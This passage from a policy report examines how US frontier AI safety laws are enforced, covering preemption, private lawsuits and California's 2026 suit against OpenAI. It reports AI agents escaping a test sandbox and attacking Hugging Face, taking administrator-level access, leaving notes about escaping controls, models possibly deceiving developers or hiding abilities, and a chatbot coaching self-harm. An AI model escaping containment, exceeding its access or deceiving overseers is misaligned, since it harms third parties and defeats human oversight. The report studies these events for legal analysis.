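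The method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If the chance of a near miss were 5%, the punitive award would have to be $180 billion, which is more than the company is worth, so the company again could not pay in full. The chance has to be at least 9% in this example.

The recent Hugging Face break-in makes near misses seem less hypothetical. Dickinson Wright notes that OpenAI has described it as the most severe activity of its kind by its models so far. Under ordinary rules, Hugging Face could probably claim little more than the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Under Weil's proposal, a court would also consider how much worse the same failure could have been.

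The chance of catastrophe is very hard to estimate. Reasonable experts might put it at one in a hundred or one in a million, and the award would vary by a factor of 10,000 depending on which of them the jury believed. There is also a constitutional problem, because the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will be acceptable, and a $30 billion award would be 3,000 times the $10 million in compensation. The court has sometimes let judges consider the harm that might have occurred, but an award this large would still be vulnerable on appeal. Weil is right about what to charge for, but courts probably could not charge the full amount without a major change in the law.

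### Proving that the model caused the harm

Even a company with enough money to pay damages may escape liability because the victims cannot prove causation. If a terrorist used a model, two textbooks and help from a former laboratory worker to release a pathogen, the victims' families would normally have to show that the attack would probably have failed without the model. The developer would argue that the terrorist could have found the same information elsewhere, and that the deliberate crime relieved the company of responsibility. If the claim depended on the developer's failure to run a laboratory test, the families would also have to show that the test would have revealed the danger and led the company to fix it.

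Panellists in Keith's report said liability would be hard to establish in some cases, such as when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong or when several parties have modified an open-source model. Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but still has to show that the model caused the injury.

A legislature could make causation easier to prove by requiring developers to keep logs of dangerous requests for several years, and by letting a court infer that any logs a company destroyed would have hurt its case. It could also shift the burden of proof to the developer once victims had shown that the model gave substantial help with the attack. Both changes would make more sense than dropping the causation requirement, which would make a developer pay for crimes its model had nothing to do with.

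### The case against private suits

Opponents worry most about lawsuits over technicalities. SB 53 requires a transparency report to list the languages a model supports. If a company with a million users forgot one language, and every user could claim $5,000 as under New Jersey's privacy provisions, the company could owe $5 billion for an error that endangered nobody. The lawyer Scott Christie, whom Landes quotes, warned that A5607's fixed damages and strict liability could mean "hundreds of thousands and perhaps millions of dollars per lawsuit".

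Few such cases would reach a verdict. A company might pay $2 million to settle a weak claim that would cost $5 million to defend. The lawyers would take a share, each user would get a few dollars, and the company would leave its safeguards unchanged. A serious claim could do just as little for safety if the company paid the victims to keep its documents secret.

Private suits could also make developers disclose less. SB 53 already gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, and thousands of possible plaintiffs would strengthen it. Engineers might stop writing frank memos about dangers because a jury could later read the memos. This objection is serious because so much of the American system depends on what companies choose to write down.

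Supporters can answer most of these objections by separating the four kinds of suit. The forgotten language is a problem only for a private right of action with fixed damages. A negligence claim requires an injury, so a paperwork error alone can't support one. Retaliation suits are even easier to justify, since they protect people who reveal what a company would prefer to hide.

The reply on disclosure only partly succeeds. Saying nothing is risky for a developer in an injury case, because a jury may think a company that ran no tests and gave no warnings was careless. A legislature can also require particular tests and set minimum contents for frameworks, as the FRONTIER Act would, so that a company could not protect itself by writing less. But neither the risk of losing a lawsuit nor such a law would make an engineer put a private doubt in an email.

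A more limited private right of action would avoid the worst of these problems. People could ask a court to make a developer follow its own framework, but they could not sue for money and would first have to give the attorney general 60 days to act. Some American pollution laws let citizens sue on similar terms. A court could award legal fees for a serious violation and refuse them for a trivial one, so lawyers would have little reason to look for missing languages. A watchdog group could make the developer send its model to the second laboratory before anyone was hurt. The group would still need to find out that the test was missing, so these suits would work best alongside Illinois's published audits.

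## State or federal enforcement

State officials, auditors and whistleblowers can rely on a state AI law only while it remains valid, and Congress can override it. Federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict, a principle called preemption. Congress can override many state laws or very few, and it can let state officials help enforce whatever replaces them.

### How preemption works

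Suppose a federal law gave developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and one state gave them only 24. The kind of preemption Congress had chosen would determine whether the state's deadline still applied.

- Subject preemption: states may not have their own rules on incident reporting, so the 24-hour deadline falls even though a company could easily meet both. Critics call this a federal ceiling.
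- Conflict preemption: a state rule falls only if it contradicts the federal law or obstructs its purpose. The 24-hour deadline would probably survive, because a company that met it would also meet the federal one.
- Floor preemption: state rules survive if they protect the public more than the federal law does. The 24-hour deadline would stand, but California's 15-day deadline would not.

Conflict preemption applies even if Congress says nothing about it. Preemption clauses that go further usually have exceptions, often for general consumer and injury law. Under such an exception, a person hurt by a model could still sue for negligence.

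Congress can also let state attorneys general enforce the federal law, but under the anti-commandeering doctrine it cannot order them to. Hung (2026) examines this and other constitutional limits in a law journal article on AI preemption.

### Attempts to override state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In December, legislators removed a similar ban on state regulation from the annual defence bill, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*. Attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia, including Republicans, had urged Congress not to block state AI laws, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

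President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), assigned tasks to several parts of the government.

- The Justice Department had to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money.
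- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

The order could not cancel a state law by itself. The Justice Department would have to sue and win, as JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* explains. The department set up its task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department had still not published its list, due in March, when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* appeared.

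Elon Musk's company xAI filed that lawsuit on April 9, challenging a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department joined on April 24, apparently its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Colorado replaced the law in May before any court had ruled, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The Justice Department had argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument has little to do with safety frameworks or incident reports, so the case provides almost no evidence about whether SB 53 would survive a challenge.

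Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* identifies two arguments that would fit a frontier law better. The first is that New York's rules would in effect control how a company manages its models everywhere, and so interfere with interstate commerce. This looks fairly weak, since in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California pork rule that mostly affected farms in other states. The second, that the state is forcing companies to speak, is more serious. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that its views on catastrophic risk deserve the same protection, although a state would find it easier to defend a duty to report plain facts, such as a theft of model weights.

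The administration has had more success with political pressure. A Utah bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, would have required large frontier developers to produce safety plans and incident reports. A state House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable bill", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

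### What the bills in Congress would override

The June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that it preserved general laws and state authority over models from deployment onwards. The bar went well beyond catastrophic risk. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Trahan's office, it would cover a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Fiefia, who later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", was one of 203 state lawmakers who objected.

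The FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors introduced in July, has a narrower bar on state rules but no expiry date. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own use of AI. California's rule against retaliating against whistleblowers would probably survive too, because it falls outside the three areas.

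The clause could leave a gap of up to a year in which neither the states nor the federal government can require large developers to publish a safety framework. It has no delayed start date, but those developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish a federal framework. A state could argue that its existing law isn't "new", but the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise.

The act also bars state AI laws from requiring incident reports for any AI model, while the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. If thieves stole a dangerous biology model trained with less computing power than a frontier model, the act would not require a report, and a state could not pass an AI law requiring one.

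However, the three areas do not clearly include a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one New York dropped. States might still be able to pass that much tougher rule even if they could no longer require paperwork. Developers would surely argue that such a ban obstructed the federal scheme.

Anthropic's draft would override some state laws in the same three areas, Baker Botts notes.

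| | State rules it would bar | For how long | Could California still enforce its framework duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most regulation of AI | 10 years | No |
| June 2026 draft | Laws specifically on model development | 3 years | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits, incident reporting | No end date | Probably not |
| Trahan's November revision | Only rules less protective than the federal ones | No final text yet | Yes, if it was more protective |
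| Anthropic's draft | Some laws in the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act | Not public | Probably not |

The revision in the table followed the November elections, in which Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. On November 19, Trahan released a plan for "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Any bill that does not pass by early January must be reintroduced in the new Congress.

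National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that the push for preemption in Congress will stall. But President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a strong federal law without preemption will also be hard to pass. For now, the state laws will most likely stay in force, and the Justice Department will still be able to challenge them.

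### The case for one federal enforcer

The federal government has information about weapons that states lack. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nerve agent, a tester may need classified information about which steps are hard. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) that states should not have to make national security decisions for the whole country or carry out highly technical reviews. CSIS reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

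This is a convincing reason for the federal government to do the testing, but a much weaker reason to stop states from suing, because many violations don't involve secrets. A state lawyer doesn't need a security clearance to find out whether a company published its framework or ran a test it had promised.

Industry groups emphasise the cost of following many different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out. The figure is also weak evidence about the three frontier safety laws, which are already very similar. A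 developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency, can meet all three states' deadlines.

The patchwork of state laws could get worse, because RAISE Act 2.0 would let New York limit the computing power a company uses for training, and other states might choose different limits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that under a federal floor the most onerous state law in effect becomes the national standard. People in Ohio would then live with New York's decision about how fast AI should advance, although they had no vote on it. Congress is the more democratic place to decide rules that affect the whole country this much.

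Accepting preemption may also be necessary to get a stronger law. The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials much stronger powers than California's have. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, though he said it still had flaws. Someone who cares mainly about safety could reasonably give up three modest state laws to get it, provided the federal government enforces the new law.

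### The case for keeping state enforcers

States have passed frontier AI laws, but Congress has not. If Congress had adopted the 2025 moratorium, US law would probably not require developers to publish safety frameworks today. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked Senate leaders in a September letter for federal standards that states could exceed. They warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

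Having several enforcers also makes enforcement harder to stop. The president can replace a commerce secretary or tell the Justice Department to drop a case, but cannot dismiss New York's attorney general, whom voters elect. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have to win over officials in several states as well as Washington. This protection is incomplete, as the Utah episode shows, because the White House can discourage a friendly state from passing a law, though it has not stopped California, New York or Illinois.

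State officials are already using their powers. New York was investigating OpenAI by September, and California was examining the Hugging Face break-in, according to Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026).

Still, many state attorneys general do not think state law is enough. On September 24, 2026, a bipartisan group of 26, representing 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, asked Congress to regulate AI. "Federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters," they wrote in a letter that ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) covered. They asked for federal safety testing and uniform incident reporting. They also wanted state officials to be able to enforce both federal and state rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

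Both sides of the preemption debate want a federal regulator and disagree mainly about whether it should be the only one. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. That division is sensible if the federal government regulates those risks, but if it doesn't, the states would have given up authority over the harms that matter most.

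### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI has proposed a way to get uniform rules without waiting for Congress. States would pass matching laws until these amount to a national standard, which Congress could later adopt. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism". The laws would share requirements for published safety frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits. Lehane warns states against adding much else.

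Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's lobbying on SB 53, said it "seems kinda like normal federalism to me", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. States have long copied one another's laws, but it is new for a regulated company to promote the text. This could make the rules more consistent, but it could also make OpenAI's preferred law an informal ceiling, because legislators who wanted stricter rules would be accused of creating a patchwork.

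In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The request is a good argument for letting states set different rules. If one state finds a gap, it can close it and the others can copy the fix. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, they would have to wait for Congress or the under secretary to act.

### Sharing the work

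A state can reduce duplication by accepting compliance with a federal rule in place of its own. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services do this for incident reports if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and while it does, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting rules. A developer that breaks the federal standard also violates SB 53, so California's attorney general can sue and the federal government can enforce its own standard.

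Congress can let states enforce a federal law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. The FTC writes and enforces the rules, but state attorneys general can also sue in federal court. They must normally notify the FTC first, and cannot start a case against a company while the FTC is suing it over the same violation. The act overrides only state rules that are inconsistent with it.

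States were slow to use their power to enforce COPPA, the federal children's online privacy law. The federal rules took effect in 2000, and Texas brought what appear to be the first state cases in 2007. Later cases were larger. In 2018, Oath, the company that owned AOL, paid New York $4.95 million over advertising aimed at children. The next year, New York and the FTC won a $170 million settlement from Google and YouTube, of which New York received $34 million. In 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta, partly under COPPA. States can therefore add to federal enforcement without writing 50 sets of rules, but they may take years to start using a right to sue.

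The FRONTIER Act borrows much of this design. State attorneys general who opt in could seek up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. They could also seek injunctions for violations of the rules on outside assessments. California's attorney general would lose the power to enforce most of SB 53 but could gain stronger remedies than it provides.

The bill would let the federal government keep more control than it has under COPPA. In cases about outside assessments, a federal lawsuit would block new state suits over the same violations and pause any that states had already filed. An administration friendly to the developer could take over a state's case and settle it cheaply. The bill says attorneys general opt in "pursuant to" the under secretary's regulations, but it does not require the under secretary to write them. An under secretary who wanted to keep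 the states out could delay the regulations indefinitely.

Congress could fix both problems by writing into the act itself a right for state attorneys general to sue, and by letting a state's case continue if the federal government filed later. It could also keep each state rule in force until the federal duty replacing it took effect. Companies would still end up with one set of duties, and no single official could prevent their enforcement.

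## What the first year of enforcement has shown

California's SB 53 was the only state frontier AI law in force during 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, mainly because the company's AI agents had attacked another company. But by early December he did not appear to have sought a penalty from any developer under SB 53.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came from outside government, about six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Nolan (2026), in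 *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company read it as requiring the safeguards only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. The company also said that the model had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts.

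The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

To win a case, the attorney general would first have to prove what the framework promised on the day of the release. If its text required the safeguards for every model with a high cybersecurity rating, OpenAI's report added a new condition. A developer that changes its framework must publish and justify the new version, and a passage in a report on one model might not meet that requirement. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and they might read a safety framework the same way. An honest misreading of the framework would not excuse OpenAI, because SB 53's good-faith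 exception covers only statements.

If OpenAI's reading was right, the case would depend on how autonomous the model was, which no one can determine from public documents. The attorney general would need the test results, the internal experts' reasoning, and someone able to judge whether the proxy tests were any good. An auditor like the ones Illinois will require could have asked for those records without waiting for a complaint.

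Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It may have investigated and found the case weak, or it may never have opened an investigation. Prosecutors have good reasons not to discuss companies they might never charge. But a regulator with the power to write rules could have said, without accusing anyone, how specific such a clause must be, and other developers would know what the law requires.

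The episode somewhat supports the case for disclosure, because a small watchdog could compare a published promise with a new model within days of its release. That would have been much harder if the framework had been secret. But companies can respond to such scrutiny by promising less. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute review that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds.

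### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the reporting duty

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, hundreds of AI agents running on the company's models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the attack. KQED and Politico both reported that it fell outside the law's disclosure rules, and the law's definitions of the four kinds of critical safety incident mostly support this.

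| Kind of incident | Did the Hugging Face attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results | No, because there were no reports of death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | No, because the known damage was far below the law's threshold |
| A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results | OpenAI lost control, but again there were no reports of death or injury |
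| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The law's exclusion for safety evaluations may not cover OpenAI's test, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes evaluations of this kind. The fourth category, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also describes, concerns models that use deception to defeat their developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and nobody had told the agents to deceive OpenAI or leave the test environment. The attorney general could therefore argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. He would still have to prove that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than just exploiting a technical flaw, and that their conduct showed a materially higher risk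 of catastrophe.

California lawmakers deliberately required actual harm. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53's amendments lists one that narrowed some categories of incident to those "that actually result in harm". New York and Illinois copied the definitions, so their laws will have the same gap when they take effect in January, though New York's new office could close it in that state by using its power to ask for more.

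Although OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, SB 53 still required the company to follow its safety framework, which must cover risks from models it uses internally. The law also barred OpenAI from misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The attorney general could seek a penalty if OpenAI broke either duty.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED he still considered it strong. But Mission Local later reported that Wiener and several AI safety experts thought it had been a mistake to abandon SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill. Calvin said SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and require companies to do more to prevent such incidents. It's hard to know whether a yearly audit would have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, because the environment might have changed several times since the auditor's last visit. An auditor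 could more easily have checked whether anyone was watching the agents.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for potentially serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web reports that OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

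That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack without requiring an injury, but not an agent's attack on its own developer. The California Attorney General's office's later *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that a swarm of experimental agents had obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Such access seems at least as worrying as a break-in at another company, because agents might be able to use it to switch off the controls meant to contain them.

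Monitoring is the most useful part of the proposal. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly has less to report. But only the company learns what monitoring finds unless the law also requires it to report the findings. California would also need to change the definition of a critical safety incident.

In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, says the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards caused great cost and delay. The legislature could largely avoid this problem by applying the monitoring duty only to large frontier developers, as it already does with the duty to publish a framework.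 A smaller company able to train a dangerous model would then be exempt from monitoring, but would still have to report incidents it knew about.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico reported that lawmakers might not have time to act on it. The company had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, so some scepticism about its motives is reasonable. Even so, it is useful for a frontier developer to say publicly that its models can be dangerous before they are released.

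### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. At the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI for information, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. In *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, Reuters describes the case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on its allegations.

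California alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, although it had assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw such tests. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

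International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as polluting a river. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

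The claim about misleading statements looks more likely to succeed because a court can compare what OpenAI said with what it did. The nuisance claim is more ambitious. Only a limited number of organisations are known to have been harmed so far, so the state has to rely heavily on harm that might happen later. But if it succeeded, California would have a legal basis for requiring safe testing even from a company that had never promised it.

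The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, even though the state accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public, which resembles what SB 53 forbids. An internal policy counts under SB 53 only if it is part of the published framework. A misleading statement about safeguards counts only if it concerns catastrophic risk, so the state's lawyers would have to connect the testing to a possible disaster on the scale that SB 53 defines. The Unfair Competition Law does not require the policy to be part of a published framework or the statement to concern catastrophic risk.

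The older law also offers better remedies. California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the violations, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would require monitoring systems and secure test environments. SB 53's enforcement clause does not provide for such orders. The state also asks for the return of money or property obtained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a court order would probably improve safety more than either penalty.

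### The 80 incidents and the subpoena

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK rightly cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial and others worse than any the public has heard about.

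California says it lacks detailed information about all the incidents because OpenAI refused to provide it. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigations.

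OpenAI denies the allegation. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). California points to an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. Pusateri also told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

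Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days of OpenAI's. These disclosures may help OpenAI argue that its safeguards were no worse than its competitors', but they don't rebut the charge that it misled people about its precautions. They are also a good reason to write a rule for the whole industry, since an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Meta.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in the lawsuit, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow notes that the public may learn much less if the two sides settle before trial.

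### Investigations outside California

Fifteen state attorneys general have demanded that OpenAI preserve every record of the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web reports in *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* that the demand covers any notes an agent left "for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls. The group includes Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general, whose office says in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the group contends OpenAI's experimental model lacked adequate safeguards. A demand to preserve records does not require a company to hand them over, but courts can punish a company that destroys evidence after receiving one. Any notes the agents left might help show whether they deceived OpenAI, which matters for SB 53's fourth kind of incident.

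In October, a bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Those cases concern a product already on sale, so they provide little evidence of how well states can police the testing of new models.

The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the whole industry, although Myrow warns that such investigations can take years. Criminal law is a poor fit because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, generally requires intent, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing, people would call it espionage and probably a violation of the act.

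New York's attorney general announced her AI enforcement unit the day after California sued, but her state's frontier law does not take effect until January. The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on August 2, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The Commission can fine a provider for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information, while an American attorney general who receives a poor answer to a subpoena usually has to ask a court to order a better one.

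Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, have gone to court too. On November 12, they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, such as an attempt by agents to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits want a court order against all five companies, but they may have trouble getting one because private plaintiffs under this law, unlike the attorney general, must show that they lost money or property.

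### Missing duties, missing information and missing will

The events of 2026 most strongly suggest that the law is missing some duties. SB 53 does not directly require a developer to test dangerous models in a secure environment or to monitor them during testing. If the courts reject California's nuisance claim, a developer that has promised nothing about its testing may have no clear duty to the public until someone gets hurt.

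A wider reporting duty would have made little difference to the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, sooner than SB 53's 15-day deadline would have required. The duty would matter more when the victim doesn't notice the intrusion. Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers found them. In September, OpenAI published a policy promising to err on the side of transparency about such incidents. The attorney general could enforce that promise under SB 53 if it were part of OpenAI's safety framework.

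The evidence on information powers is more mixed. If California's account is accurate, its attorney general could not get a full description of incidents that OpenAI had already counted, even with a subpoena. An inspector or auditor with a right to read the company's logs might solve that problem, but higher penalties or more reporting duties would not. However, OpenAI disputes the account, and the lawsuit came only about seven weeks after the September subpoena. Companies and prosecutors often argue for longer than that about what a subpoena covers. The investigation also produced the figure of more than 80 incidents, which SB 53's reporting rules had not.

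By suing OpenAI, California's attorney general has shown that he is willing to act against a powerful local company. AI-related businesses in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An official who feared upsetting the industry would have had good reason to leave the case to the federal government.

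However, the Hugging Face attack would have been hard for any attorney general to ignore because it was international news. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex is a better test of routine enforcement because it involved a technical promise and no known victim, and the public still doesn't know whether anyone in Bonta's office examined it. The attorney general's yearly summary of whistleblower reports under SB 53 does not have to cover complaints from watchdogs. If it also had to include the number of such complaints received, examined and closed, outsiders could begin to tell whether a lack of enforcement was due to a weak law or an inactive attorney general.

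## How specialised regulators have performed in other industries

Supporters of a specialised AI regulator expect it to find problems that an attorney general would miss. Specialised regulators in other industries have often found problems early, but they have been much less reliable at making companies fix them in time. Their performance depended heavily on their staff, their funding and what the law required them to do when they found a problem.

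### One California law with two enforcers

California's privacy law offers the most direct comparison, because the attorney general and a dedicated agency both enforce it. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets people stop a business from selling their personal data, among other rights. At first only the attorney general enforced it, and in 2018 Xavier Becerra, then attorney general, complained that lawmakers had imposed "unworkable obligations" on his office, according to PubKGroup's *California AG Rips Lawmakers for “Unworkable” Provisions in New Data Privacy Law*. Lawmakers were considering $700,000 and five staff positions to help him write the rules, Hunton's *California Lawmakers Consider Additional Resources* (2018) reported. The office announced its first settlement, with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, in 2022, two years after enforcement began.

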